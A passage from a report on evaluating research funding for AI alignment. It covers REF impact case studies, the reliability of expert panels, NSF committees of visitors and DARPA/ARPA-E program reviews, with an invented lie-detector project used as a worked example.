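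| Details of the impact | About 1,500 words | How the research led to the impact, who benefited and when, with evidence |
| References | 6 | Key outputs of the research |
| Sources | 10, including at most 5 people | Corroboration from outside the university |

The lengths of the first three parts are suggestions, but together they can't exceed 2,200 words. These limits come from the impact guidance before its final revision in November 2026. The final guidance confirms the dates and the 25% weight. *Final REF 2029 guidance arrives* (Roberts, 2026) describes two changes to the impact section and mentions none to the limits. The template for uploading case studies is now simpler, and universities no longer have to flag case studies that continue from an earlier REF.

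The research behind a case study must date from between 2008 and 2028, and the university's staff must have done it while working there. If a researcher moves, the old university keeps the right to claim the impact, so a university can't improve its score by hiring people whose earlier work was influential. Work done solely by research students doesn't qualify.

These rules exclude a lot of alignment research. No university could submit a case study based on Paul Christiano's RLHF work at OpenAI. Fellowship programs such as MATS and nonprofits such as Redwood Research couldn't submit case studies at all, because only universities and other higher education institutions take part.

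The references in a case study don't have to be printed academic work, so a testing tool or a forum post might qualify if it meets the REF's definition of research. Before REF 2029, the underlying research had to be of at least two-star quality, but the funding bodies dropped this requirement because it was burdensome and excluded valuable local work. Universities can also submit confidential case studies under special arrangements.

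The sources could be public reports, internal documents or statements from users. A panel sees them only if it requests an audit, and the REF team audits a proportion of case studies. Otherwise the panel judges the text alone, without following links or relying on what its members already know. A group that writes "see the company's report for details" gets no credit for those details, so it should put the important figures in the text.

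### The contribution test and the star grades

Before grading a case study, the panel decides whether the research made a "distinct and material contribution" to the impact, meaning that without the research, the impact would not have happened or would have been significantly smaller. If the panel decides it did not, it marks the case study as unclassified, however large the impact was.

The test requires a judgment about the counterfactual, but only to establish contribution, not attribution. Several universities can claim the same impact if each one passes, even using the same description of it, so a funder who adds up their results will count it more than once.

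In the earlier example, a rival group would have published an equally good detector six months later. The guidance also doesn't specify whether a six-month delay is enough for the impact to count as "significantly reduced". The first group can help the panel by stating how long its head start was and what happened during it.

Panels grade the impact for *reach* and *significance*. Imperial College London's *Engagement and impact* describes reach as the number and diversity of beneficiaries, and significance as how much their outcomes improved. Reach doesn't depend on geography, so a local benefit can score as highly as an international one. In the 2014 exercise, panels judged the two together instead of scoring them separately.

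Four stars means "outstanding" reach and significance, three stars "very considerable", two stars "considerable" and one star "recognised but modest", according to the University of Warwick. The scale has no numerical thresholds, so the panel has to decide whether, for example, a large effect on one AI company counts for more than a small effect on ten. REF 2029 (2026) announced that all four main panels, which supervise the subject panels, had agreed shared criteria for the first time. The detailed criteria and an annex on developing case studies are in REF 2029's *Panel criteria and working methods*.

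The funding bodies publish the percentage of a unit's case studies that earned each grade, but not the grade of each one. Outsiders can sometimes work out individual grades, because if a unit's entire impact profile is four stars, all its case studies earned four stars. This is probably how Imperial can offer its researchers a directory of 2021 case studies with known scores.

### The Cambridge case study on existential risk

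The University of Cambridge's case study *Existential Risk*, submitted in philosophy, describes the influence of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which works on threats that could cause human extinction or the collapse of civilization. It concerns policy and the misuse of AI more than alignment, but it shares with alignment research the problem that the harm to be prevented hasn't happened. Its grade isn't public.

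Most of the claims about AI come from *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report that followed a workshop the Cambridge center organized with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. It described how criminals, governments and others might misuse AI and recommended more care in publishing research.

| Claim | Evidence listed | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| The report influenced policy discussions | Citations in a House of Lords report and in a report by a US public-private program | Some authors of policy reports knew of it; both citations are in footnotes |
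| The center significantly influenced the European Commission's white paper on AI | A copy of the advice that the center submitted | The center gave the advice |
| OpenAI delayed publishing some results in early 2019, in accordance with the report's recommendation | A testimonial from a program lead at the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition | Someone familiar with the field supported the claim |
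| The center helped develop publication norms for AI companies | The same testimonial | The center contributed to a document that companies could use |

The evidence for influence on the white paper is the weakest, because the Commission could have received the same advice from others. To show influence, Cambridge would need to compare a draft from before its submission with the final text, or ask the officials who wrote the white paper.

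The OpenAI claim is more important because it concerns a company's action, delaying the release of the largest version of GPT-2, a language model. But Cambridge listed no statement from OpenAI, and some of the report's co-authors worked there. They may have learned from the report, or already favored more caution and written that into it. Two months after the report appeared, OpenAI announced in its charter that it expected safety concerns to reduce how much it published. An assessor could ask the employees when they first discussed withholding a model, and whether anyone at OpenAI cited the report during the GPT-2 decision.

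Even if the report caused the delay, it is unclear whether the delay reduced any risk. OpenAI released the full model in November 2019 and reported no strong evidence of misuse by then. That could mean the delay gave people time to prepare, or that the model was never very dangerous.

Cambridge's best evidence about the counterfactual concerns policy on future generations, not AI. A coordinator of a parliamentary group on future generations said the group would not exist without the center's research. Lord Bird, a member of the House of Lords, confirmed that his campaign for a Future Generations Bill would not have started without the center. These statements are far more convincing than a footnote because they come from the people who made the decisions. They aren't fully independent, though, because the center ran the parliamentary group's secretariat for its first year.

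The case study shows that the center changed what some politicians and officials paid attention to, and that it helped create a parliamentary group and a draft bill. The evidence that it changed the conduct of AI companies is suggestive. The case study contains no estimate of how much the risk of catastrophe fell. The REF doesn't require one, because changes in awareness, policy and practice are all impacts under its definition. A funder who wants to know whether its grants made the world safer would therefore learn less from a high REF grade than it might expect.

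Six of the twelve listed sources are testimonials. The case study names two of the people who wrote them, including Lord Bird, but it identifies the program lead at the Partnership on AI only by role and doesn't quote that person's testimonial. An outside reader therefore can't check what the program lead wrote about AI companies.

### What analysts learned from thousands of case studies

Researchers at King's College London and Digital Science analyzed the text of 6,679 case studies from the 2014 exercise. They counted 3,709 different routes from a type of research to a type of impact, so funders had no typical path to use as a template. More than 80% of the case studies drew on research from several disciplines. The numbers in the case studies were so varied and inconsistent that the analysts doubted anyone could build reliable impact metrics from them.

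For the 2021 exercise, Research England and its parent body commissioned RAND Europe (2023) to convert the case studies into a structured dataset and analyze them. The dataset is useful for finding out what kinds of impact universities claim. But no analysis of these documents can show how often research has an impact, because each university submitted only its best examples.

### The cost

Evaluations for the funding bodies estimated that the whole exercise cost about £246 million in 2014 and £471 million in 2021, with universities bearing most of the cost. The 2021 results will guide about eight years of funding at £2 billion a year, so the exercise cost about 3% of the money involved. That expense is justified if the REF directs the money much better than a simpler formula would, but nobody has measured whether it does.

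The case studies were a smaller part of the cost. RAND Europe estimated a median cost of about £7,500 per case study in 2014. A funder with twelve alignment groups would spend about £180,000 on two case studies per group, which is little compared with a budget of hundreds of millions. But the work would take time from a small number of researchers, and the same few people would probably have to write, corroborate and grade the case studies.

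The REF team has tried to reduce the work by asking the smallest units for only one case study and by dropping the two-star threshold. Roberts thinks the final rules are a sincere attempt to do so, but that any reduction may be fairly marginal.

### Criticisms and replies

Many critics object that universities report only their successes. The REF rules are deliberately designed this way because the funding bodies want to reward outstanding impact, and one great success may matter more than many modest ones. This reasoning is fair if the purpose is to reward excellence or to show the public what research can achieve. It doesn't help a funder who wants to learn which approaches work, because a group with one success in two attempts looks the same as a group with one success in fifty.

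In 2014, universities chose which staff to submit, so they could reduce the number of case studies a unit needed by leaving out a few people. The REF 2029 team will instead calculate the size of each unit from national staff records, which makes it harder to reduce the number this way.

A second criticism is that panels reward good writing. Reichard, Reed and colleagues (2020) compared high-scoring and low-scoring case studies from 2014 and found that the high-scoring ones were clearer, linked causes to effects more explicitly, and expressed less uncertainty. They also described larger and more specific benefits, so the panels may have been rewarding better evidence. But if authors believe that admitting doubt lowers their score, they will leave out what an assessor of alignment research most needs to know, such as how likely it is that another group would have produced the same result.

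The REF audits claims and requires sources from outside the university. Audits can catch false statements. They are less likely to catch a true but one-sided account, such as one in which the author mentions that a company adopted a method and omits that the company had nearly finished its own version.

Panels also have to compare numbers that measure different things. One group might report that 100 million people use a chatbot that its detector helped to test, while another reports that three regulators adopted its test procedure. The number of users mostly reflects the company's commercial success. The REF team encourages but doesn't require universities to follow standard guidelines for presenting figures, and standard units wouldn't solve this problem. Defenders would reply that the REF uses expert panels instead of a formula for this reason. Whether panel members agree with each other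 then depends on how the panel works.

The template also lacks a section for harm caused by the research, a weakness that matters more for alignment research than for most fields. A university whose staff had helped to develop RLHF could describe more helpful chatbots at length without mentioning the argument that ChatGPT shortened the time available to prepare for more powerful AI. The panel would have no reason to raise that argument, because its members judge only the submitted text.

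People who run the REF defend it mainly on grounds of accountability. Louise Kenny, chair of the medicine and life sciences panel, argues that the public is owed careful funding of the best research. Tom Rodden, chair of the physical sciences, engineering and mathematics panel, says that other countries look to the REF as a model. Neither argument shows that panels grade impact accurately, but Kenny's is a good reason to make funders and universities publish their evidence. Before 2014, nobody collected impact case studies from every UK university, so critics had much less to examine.

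### An alignment result as a case study

Suppose the invented detector group works in a university unit with 15 staff, and Company B now runs the detector before each release. All figures below are invented.

The summary should describe one specific change, such as "Since March 2027, Company B has used our detector to test its models before release. It found false medical answers that other tests missed, and the company retrained the model to correct them." The research section would explain how the detector works and cite the paper, the code and an independent replication.

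The impact section needs figures. Before one release, Company B's tests found 40 kinds of false medical answer. When its engineers reran the tests without the detector, they found 34 of the 40. The company corrected all 40, and the share of dangerous answers to a fixed set of medical questions fell from 2.0% to 0.5%.

The detector alone found only 6 of the 40 problems, or 15%, so crediting it with the whole drop of 1.5 percentage points would overstate its impact. If all 40 contributed equally, its share of the drop is 0.15 × 1.5 = 0.225 percentage points. With a million medical questions a month, that would be about 2,250 fewer dangerous answers a month. The panel could fairly ask whether users' questions resemble the test questions, and how many people would have acted on the answers.

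The panel would probably challenge several other points:

| Sentence in the draft | Challenge | What the group could add |
|---|---|---|
| "The detector was essential to the release" | The company found 34 of the 40 problems without it | The comparison above, and whether the other six were especially dangerous |
| "Company B confirms the benefit" | The engineer who confirmed it used to belong to the group | A statement from someone with no ties to the group, such as the head of testing |
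| "Our student's method made this possible" | Work done solely by a student is ineligible | Evidence of what the university's staff contributed |
| "Twenty million people are safer" | Most of them never ask medical questions | The number of relevant questions, with its source |
| "The detector will stop future models from deceiving their developers" | This is an anticipated impact | Nothing; the group should delete the sentence |

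The second challenge shows a gap in the REF's rules. The statement meets the requirement for external sources because the former member now works for Company B, but it is not independent.

A funder can keep the case study format but change the rules that make it a poor guide to a whole body of work. Each of its twelve groups could write one case study about a project of its choice and another about a project that the funder picks at random from the group's past grants. Every case study would include a section on harms and one on what would probably have happened without the project. The groups would still write 24 case studies in total, so the cost would be about the same as for two successes per group. The randomly chosen projects would give the funder a rough idea of how often its grants lead to any change outside research.

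## Using expert panels and committees of visitors

REF panels grade only the examples that universities choose to submit. A funder can get a less selective picture by appointing its own panel, giving it the files on both successful and failed grants, and asking what the grants achieved. Experts can notice things that counts don't measure, such as a negative result that saved other groups a year of work. But they often disagree, and the funder has to plan for that.

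### How to run a retrospective panel

Suppose the funder with twelve alignment groups wants a panel to judge its past grants. The usual procedure has six steps:

1. The funder's staff write the questions, then look for people who can answer them. Someone who didn't make the grants should have the final say on members, and nominees should declare their ties to the groups before they see any files.
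2. Staff assemble the same evidence for every project, such as the original proposal, the cost, the outputs, a log of contacts with users and statements from those users. If there are too many projects to read, they draw a random sample.
3. Members score each project alone, using written descriptions of the grades, before anyone discusses it.
4. They meet, start with the projects on which they disagree most, and then score again, as the Retrosight panelists did.
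5. The chair writes a report with the scores, the reasons for them and recommendations.
6. The funder answers each recommendation in writing, and the next panel checks what it did.

A funder with several panels also has to make sure they apply the same standards. REF 2029's *Main panel responsibilities* assigns this task to the four main panels.

### Committees of visitors at the National Science Foundation

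The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research, has used *committees of visitors* since the 1970s, groups of outside experts who periodically review how a program chose its grants. The Government Performance and Results Act of 1993 required federal agencies to set performance goals and report on them every year, so from fiscal year 1999 NSF also asked the committees how much the grants had contributed to NSF's goals.

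The NSF Office of Inspector General's *Audit of NSF's Committees of Visitors* (2003) reports that in fiscal year 2001, 18 committees of 5 to 25 experts reviewed 92 of about 220 programs, in meetings of one to three days. NSF spent $471,000 on members' pay and travel, and its staff spent more than 11,000 hours on the work, or about 15 weeks of one person's time per committee. The staff time therefore probably cost more than the members' pay and travel.

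The committees answer a standard set of questions. In the first part of NSF's *Core Questions and Report Template for FY 2008*, on the choice of grants, members judged whether reviewers explained their opinions, whether the program dealt properly with conflicts of interest, and whether it funded enough innovative projects and new investigators. In the second part, on results, they named noteworthy achievements and commented on how the funded projects had together advanced NSF's goals.

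By 2022, NSF had removed results from what it asks the committees to review. Its current page, *Committees of Visitors*, also mentions only program operations and decisions on proposals, and gives a cycle of about four years instead of the earlier three. A recent committee report is therefore good evidence of how carefully NSF chose its grants but weak evidence of what they achieved. The US Department of Energy kept a somewhat broader remit. Guidance from DOE Office of Science (2021) asked committees of visitors to judge the quality of the resulting portfolio as well as the process.

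A completed report in NSF's *Core Questions and Report Template for FY 2022* (2022) shows how a committee of visitors works. Thirteen people reviewed four years of decisions by one of NSF's biology divisions. NSF advised briefing members on conflicts of interest and confidentiality first, and opening the files about four weeks before the meeting. Staff drew a random sample, covering every program, from the 3,879 proposals the division had decided on. The final sample had 276 proposals, including 186 that NSF had rejected.

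An alignment funder should copy the practice of including rejected proposals, because they provide evidence of what would have happened without its funding. If a panel traced 30 rejected projects and found that 20 had gone ahead with other money, many of the accepted projects would probably have gone ahead without the funder's grants too. The comparison is imperfect because accepted applicants may be stronger and find other money more easily.

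The 2022 committee also found that reviewers said roughly ten times as much about a proposal's scientific merit as about its benefits to society. In a survey by the National Science Board (2025), which set NSF's policies, 96% of NSF staff said it was clear how to assess scientific merit, but only 53% said the same of benefits to society. A panel of good scientists may therefore be confident in judging scientific merit, which is the least important part of an impact assessment.

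### Whether funders act on the advice

The Inspector General's auditors followed up 40 of the more than 170 recommendations in the reports they read. Program managers said they had acted on 24. They considered the other 16 infeasible or said they were already doing something similar. The auditors had to rely on these accounts because NSF didn't require anyone to record what happened after a committee reported. Five of the 11 division directors the auditors interviewed had not been in the job when the committee met. NSF agreed to keep written records and give them to the next committee, as the auditors recommended.

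Managers resisted a recommendation to fund more high-risk projects because the money would have come from proposals with better scores. An alignment panel is likely to make the same recommendation, so a funder should decide in advance whether it is willing to fund lower-scored projects.

The auditors also criticized how NSF used the committees' reports. From 2002, NSF gave these reports to a separate advisory committee, along with "nuggets", noteworthy results that staff had picked by hand. The advisory committee concluded that NSF had met all its strategic goals, but it was uneasy about the hand-picking. NSF replied, correctly, that statistical sampling isn't designed to find outstanding examples, but the 1993 law called for an account of the whole portfolio.

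### The committees in 2025 and 2026

On 15 April 2025, NSF abolished 12 of its advisory committees, including those for biology, computing and engineering, in response to an executive order on reducing the federal bureaucracy (NSF, 2025). According to ARCUS, a consortium for Arctic research, these committees had selected the members of the committees of visitors. They had also received and accepted the visitors' finished reports, as NSF's *Committee of Visitors (COV) Reporting Subgroup* described in 2008.

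NSF still describes the committees of visitors on its website, but it doesn't say who now does these two jobs, and the description isn't evidence that committees are meeting. In 2022 NSF linked to past reports, whereas the current page gives an email address for anyone who wants to inspect the records.

Other independent oversight has also shrunk. In April 2026 the Trump administration dismissed the members of the National Science Board (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *Trump administration fires independent board overseeing the National Science Foundation*). Eos' *Trump Terminates Entire National Science Board* (2026) reported that 152 advisory committees at science agencies had been eliminated. A private funder could dissolve its panel even more easily, but if it commits in advance to publishing each report, outsiders will at least notice when the reports stop.

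### How much experts agree

*Reliability* is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the things being scored, rather than from who scored them or on which day. It ranges from 0, when the scores are all noise, to 1, when they contain no noise.

Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel (2010), in *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews*, combined 48 studies covering 19,443 journal manuscripts. The average reliability was 0.34, and the average Cohen's kappa was 0.17. Reliability is often lower for reviews of grant proposals. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* cites single-reviewer reliabilities of 0.19 in the sciences, 0.21 in the humanities and social sciences, and 0.23 in medical research.

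In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) recreated the review process of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. They had 43 reviewers assess the same group of 25 applications and found no agreement about their quality. The outcome seemed to depend more on the reviewer assigned than on the proposed research.

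Holding a panel meeting doesn't solve this problem. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017), a set of talk slides, reports agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08. After discussion, it rose to 0.67 among members of the same panel but was −0.05 between different panels. The members had persuaded one another, and another panel would have reached different conclusions. A funder who sees only one panel's final scores would think the experts largely agreed.

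These results partly depend on which applications the reviewers saw. If all the applications are good, there are few real differences to detect, and reliability falls even if the reviewers are careful. But another NIH experiment, with 412 scientists and 48 proposals, also found low agreement, although only half of the proposals had been funded. In contrast, *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, a study of a European fellowship program, found high agreement both before and after groups of about three experts discussed each proposal.

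The evidence closest to alignment research comes from the NeurIPS conference. Its organizers sent 10% of submissions to two independent committees in 2014 and ran a variant of this experiment in 2021. *The Review Lottery* (2026) reports that the committees made different acceptance decisions on 25.9% of the papers they both reviewed in 2014 and 23.0% in 2021.

Because most submissions are rejected, a disagreement rate of 23% affects a large share of the accepted papers. If each committee accepts a quarter of the papers, which is close to the conference's usual rate, then 11.5% of all papers are accepted by the first committee and rejected by the second. That is 46% of the papers the first committee accepts. Committees that chose at random would have disagreed on 37.5% of papers, so the reviewers did better than chance, though not by a wide margin.

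Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, who ran the 2021 experiment, concluded in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (2023) that outcomes would become more arbitrary if the conference accepted fewer papers. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise* reports a similar pattern in grant review. Pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund 81–82% of weaker applications but only 33–35% of the top ones, and pairs with more expertise agreed no more often. An alignment funder can therefore trust a panel more to identify its weakest three groups than to rank its best three.

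Training reviewers or replacing the harsh ones would reduce disagreement only a little. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) analyzed 134,991 reviews at four Norwegian funders and found that only 3.1% of the disagreement came from stable habits of individual reviewers. Much more of it concerned particular applications, and reviewers chosen for subject expertise disagreed slightly more than general panel members. Hesselberg and colleagues expect clearer criteria and more structured reviews to help only modestly.

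Almost all of this evidence concerns proposals and manuscripts. A retrospective panel might be more reliable because it can see how the research turned out, and the fairly good agreement among Retrosight's panelists suggests this. But nobody had a second panel score the same projects. Until someone does, a funder should assume that its panel is about as unreliable as other reviewers.

### How many reviewers a panel needs

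Averaging several independent scores cancels part of the noise. If *r* is the reliability of one reviewer, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of *k* reviewers:

R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.2, five reviewers reach 5 × 0.2 / (1 + 4 × 0.2) = 1 / 1.8 ≈ 0.56. To find the number needed for a given reliability, rearrange the formula:

k = R × (1 − r) / (r × (1 − R))

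For R = 0.8, this gives 0.8 × 0.8 / (0.2 × 0.2) = 16 reviewers.

| Reviewers | Reliability of their average, if r = 0.2 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.71 |
| 16 | 0.80 |

Hesselberg and colleagues did the same calculation for a reliability of 0.75, a common threshold for "good". Using published single-reviewer reliabilities of 0.17 to 0.37, they found that each application would need 6 to 15 reviewers. Few funders use that many. McKenzie (2026) reported in *FYI science policy briefs* that NSF lowered its usual minimum from three outside reviewers to two in December 2025. If a single reviewer's reliability is 0.2, this change lowers the reliability of the average score from 0.43 to 0.33.

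The formula assumes that reviewers agree because they judge quality accurately. But they may also share a bias, such as a preference for work that resembles their own. Averaging their scores can't remove that bias, because it shifts every score in the same direction.

Suppose 10% of the variation in single scores comes from the quality of the work, 10% from a bias that all the reviewers share, and 80% from noise. Two reviewers' scores will correlate at 0.2, because they share both the quality and the bias. Averaging the scores of 16 reviewers reduces the noise to 80 / 16 = 5, while quality and bias each stay at 10. The average has a reliability of (10 + 10) / 25 = 0.8, but only 10 / 25 = 40% of its variation reflects quality. Adding more reviewers would make the panel more consistent, but quality would never account for more than half of the variation.

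### Why alignment panels are harder

About 600 people work full-time on technical AI safety, so it is difficult to find 16 qualified reviewers for one agenda. Suppose 40 people know AI control research well enough to judge it. If 25 of them have recently written a paper with one of the groups under review, and another 8 have applied to the same funder this year, only 7 are left without a conflict of interest. If the correlation between two reviewers' scores is 0.2, the average score from those 7 would have a reliability of 0.64. Reviewers of confidential company work also need permission to read it, which reduces the number further.

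The remaining seven may still have a stake. A reviewer at an AI company could be reluctant to praise work that exposes a weakness in the company's models, and one who has spent five years on a rival agenda has a reputation to protect. NSF's question about whether the program recognized and resolved conflicts suits a field with thousands of potential reviewers. In alignment research, excluding everyone with a tie might leave only people who don't understand the work.

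A better approach is to limit what members with ties decide. Former co-authors can answer factual questions, such as whether the lie detector was tested on models it wasn't built for, while members without ties grade how much the answer matters. As with interviews of users, the funder should report the result with and without the members with ties.

Alignment researchers also disagree about which problems matter. Some expect methods developed on today's models to work on much more capable systems, and others expect them to fail. Two reviewers may therefore agree on every fact about the detector and still give it a 6 and a 2 out of 7. Adding reviewers would make the average score more stable, but the funder still wouldn't know which opinion is correct.

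### Surveys that rank research directions

A survey can reach more people than a panel. In 2025 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published a survey in which 53 specialists rated 105 areas of AI reliability and security research for importance and tractability. Most of the ten highest-ranked areas concerned testing models for dangerous capabilities.

If each person's rating had a reliability of 0.2, the average rating for an area would have a reliability of 0.93 if all 53 people had rated it, but only 0.71 if ten had. Small differences in rank therefore mean little for areas with few raters. The ranking also depends on who was asked. Specialists in testing models may sincerely believe that testing is the most promising area, and a sample with more theorists could have produced a different top ten.

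The survey concerned the promise of future work, so it can't show what past research achieved. A funder can still use it to decide how much each agenda matters before the panel starts, since panelists who have already seen which groups did well may adjust their view of what matters to fit.

### Design choices that help

Panels can include members from outside the field. People who have assessed the safety of aircraft or nuclear plants know how to check whether tests support a claim that a system is safe. They are also unlikely to have friends in the groups under review or to depend on the same funder. They can't judge whether an interpretability method is technically sound, so they should work alongside specialists. On a panel of ten, three such engineers would be enough to question assumptions that the other seven share. NSF's 2022 committee had no one from industry, and the National Science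 Board has since recommended recruiting reviewers from a wider range of employers.

The NIH results suggest that discussion leads a panel to agreement that another panel would not share. The panel's report should therefore include both the pre-meeting and final scores, and members who still disagree should write a paragraph explaining why.

A funder can split a panel's scores by worldview. Before seeing any projects, each member answers a few written questions, such as whether today's methods will probably work on much more capable systems. The funder then groups members into camps by their answers and reports each camp's scores separately. The table shows invented scores out of 7 from a panel with five members in each camp.

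| Project | Members who expect today's methods to carry over | Members who expect them to fail | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie detector | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Mathematical theory of agents | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Update of an existing safety test | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The overall averages are identical, but a funder who doesn't know which camp is right might prefer the first two projects, since each would be valuable if one of the camps is right, and nobody thinks the third is very valuable.

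Once people know how a project turned out, they tend to think the result was obvious. To avoid this, panel members first read only the project's plan and its date. They write down how likely they think it is that the project's detector will work on new models, that a company will adopt it within two years, and that another group would have published something similar within a year. Then they see the results. If they gave adoption a 15% chance and it happened, the research group achieved something the panel didn't expect. If they gave a similar publication from another group a 90% chance, the research group deserves credit mainly for being early.

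Asking panel members to predict a study's results works only if they don't already know them, and in a small field many will. Members who know the results should say so and skip the question. Outsiders are useful because they are less likely to know the results, although their predictions will be less informed.

A funder can copy the NeurIPS experiment on a small scale by splitting ten reviewers into two panels of five. If there are twelve groups to judge, both panels judge the same four and each judges four of the other eight alone, so each has eight groups instead of twelve. If the panels disagree about the four groups they share, the funder shouldn't base large differences in funding on either panel's scores for the rest. Four groups are too few to measure reliability precisely, but enough to reveal a serious problem.

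## Reviewing programs at DARPA, IARPA and ARPA-E

Expert panels often have to judge grants for which nobody defined success in advance. Three US agencies ask for this definition at the start, so evaluators can compare a program's results with a goal set years earlier. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds high-risk research for the military, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) does the same for the intelligence agencies, and the Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy (ARPA-E) funds energy technology.

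### Program managers and Heilmeier's questions

These agencies hire program managers from universities, companies and government for a fixed term of a few years. A program manager proposes a technical goal, chooses several teams, called *performers*, to pursue it, and often leaves around the time the program ends. At ARPA-E, a program always has a narrow scope, a limited duration and no permanent staff, according to the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017).

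George Heilmeier, who directed DARPA in the mid-1970s, expected anyone proposing a program to answer a short list of questions. DARPA still uses them, and ARPA-E has its own version. The table paraphrases the questions and gives invented answers for the lie detector.

| Question | Answer for the lie detector | Use to a later evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| What are you trying to do, without jargon? | Catch a language model when it gives an answer that it represents as false | Check whether the group kept this aim |
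| How do people do it today, and what are the limits? | They compare answers with known facts, which fails when nobody knows the facts | Establish the starting point |
| What is new, and why might it work? | The detector reads the model's internal activity; it worked on one small model | See whether the reason for optimism was right |
| Who cares, and what difference would success make? | Teams that test models before release could catch more deception | Interview those teams |
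| What are the risks? | The detector may fail on models it wasn't built for | See whether the group tested for this |
| What will it cost? | $2 million | Compare with the actual cost |
| How long will it take? | Two years | Compare with the actual time |
| What are the midterm and final exams? | Midterm: catch 70% of planted lies in one new model while flagging at most 5% of honest answers. Final: do the same in five new models | Repeat the final exam |

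The last answer is the most useful to an evaluator because an outsider can check it without asking the group how the project went.

### Reviews during a program and evaluations afterward

Program managers review the funded teams' work throughout a program. ARPA-E staff have at least ten contacts a year with each project, including quarterly reviews and site visits. In SWITCHES, a program on new semiconductor materials for power electronics, ARPA-E canceled 2 of 14 projects within two years. The National Academies committee treated the cancellations as a sign of good management.

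These reviews help a manager decide whether to continue, change or stop a project. A retrospective evaluation assesses what the whole program achieved, including after funding ended. Both use some of the same records, such as milestones and test results, but a project that passed every review may still have had no impact.

ARPA-E's program directors revise milestones as the performers learn more, and they document the changes. Suppose the detector catches 55% of the lies in the midterm exam, and the manager lowers the final target from 70% to 50%. If the detector then catches 52%, the group has met the revised target but missed the original one. An evaluator should report both targets and the manager's reason for the change.

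### What became of DARPA's programs

Defense researchers call the move of a technology from research to its users, such as the Army, a *transition*. *Transitioning DARPA Technology* (2001), a Potomac Institute for Policy Studies report funded by DARPA, is one of the broadest counts of the agency's transitions. The researchers searched documents and interviewed staff, and found 124 unclassified products that had reached the military over about forty years. That is roughly three a year, although they give the rate as 1.6. They included a product if DARPA's role had been substantial and didn't try to divide the credit, so the list supports claims of contribution but not of attribution.

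Like the REF's case studies, such a list can't show how often programs succeed, so the researchers also traced 18 programs forward from their start in fiscal year 1991. Twelve had produced something that the military adopted in a fielded system or a major development program, a transition rate of 67%. Based on a study of commercial products, they estimated that a normal rate would have been 18% to 25%.

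They doubted that 1991 was typical. Nine of the 18 programs either aimed specifically at getting a technology into use or were joint efforts with industry. Seven of those nine succeeded, compared with five of the other nine. Even if 1991 was typical, the sample is so small that DARPA's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 44% to 84%.

The 1991 study also showed that the longer list was incomplete. The researchers had compiled that list of 1990s transitions from existing records, and it included only half of the 1991 successes. If other years were similar, DARPA had about twice as many transitions as its records showed. Transitions were missing because program managers had left, technologies had passed through several organizations, and contractors often hadn't mentioned DARPA's support. The Potomac Institute for Policy Studies adds that Congress had misinterpreted such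 counts in the past, which gives an agency a reason not to keep them.

Fourteen years later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, ran into the same difficulty. GAO's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2015) covers 150 programs that DARPA successfully completed in fiscal years 2010 to 2014. The auditors couldn't report a reliable transition rate because DARPA had defined and assessed transition inconsistently. They took a random sample of 10 programs instead and identified four factors that had contributed to success:

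- military or commercial demand for the technology;
- a link to a research area in which DARPA had a sustained interest;
- active collaboration with potential users;
- achievement of clearly defined technical goals.

GAO considered the first two factors the most important, and they were generally evident when a program began. All four are plausible, but ten programs are too few to separate their effects. Hindsight may also have made the demand look clearer to the auditors than it was at the time. Because DARPA had successfully completed all 150 programs, the sample can't show why programs fail before completion.

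DARPA says that it starts planning technology transition before a program launches, but GAO found that DARPA's periodic reviews didn't regularly assess those plans and that program managers received little training in transition. GAO recommended that DARPA assess the plans during reviews, expand the training, and share more technical data from completed programs. The Defense Department declined to order any of these changes, arguing among other things that DARPA's director already took part in transition discussions and that an office tracked the final status of programs. GAO closed all three recommendations as not implemented.

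### Famous successes, missing failures and customers

DARPA's reputation owes much to the internet and stealth aircraft. The Potomac researchers note that a year with a single transition would look poor unless the product was of similar importance. They tried to account for importance by rating each product as significant (1), very significant (2) or disruptive (3) and comparing average ratings. On this scale, three significant products add up to as much as one disruptive product such as the internet. An evaluator can avoid this problem by describing the largest success separately from what the typical program produced.

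About 90% of the successful products from the 1990s had at least reached the stage of a prototype tested in realistic conditions before they left DARPA. The researchers hadn't rated the failed products, so this doesn't establish that maturity helps. If 90% of the failures had also reached that stage, maturity made no difference. An evaluator of alignment research who interviews only the groups whose tools companies adopted will have the same problem.

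Transition also requires someone who wants the technology. In 2013 GAO reviewed other Defense Department programs, which existed to help technologies reach military users. These programs reported an average transition rate of over 70%, and many of them screened projects for demand before funding them. A funder can therefore raise its transition rate by supporting work that users already want, but that work may need its help least. The 70% is also a loose measure, because about a quarter of the projects had gone to organizations such as test centers for further development, and most programs rarely tracked what happened after transition.

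### ARPA-E compared with other funders

Under a mandate from Congress, ARPA-E asked the National Academies to evaluate its first six years. Most projects lasted about three years, so the expert committee had only about three years of completed projects to study. The committee didn't attempt a cost-benefit analysis because the data didn't allow one.

Anna Goldstein, the committee's consultant, compared ARPA-E's awards with those of two other parts of the Department of Energy: the Office of Science, which funds basic research, and the Office of Energy Efficiency and Renewable Energy (EERE), which funds more applied work. She left out projects led by national laboratories.

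| Measure | ARPA-E | Office of Science | EERE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awards with at least one publication | 44% | 27% | 18% |
| Awards with at least one patent | 13% | 2% | 5% |
| Funding per patent | $8.2 million | $18.1 million | $28.4 million |

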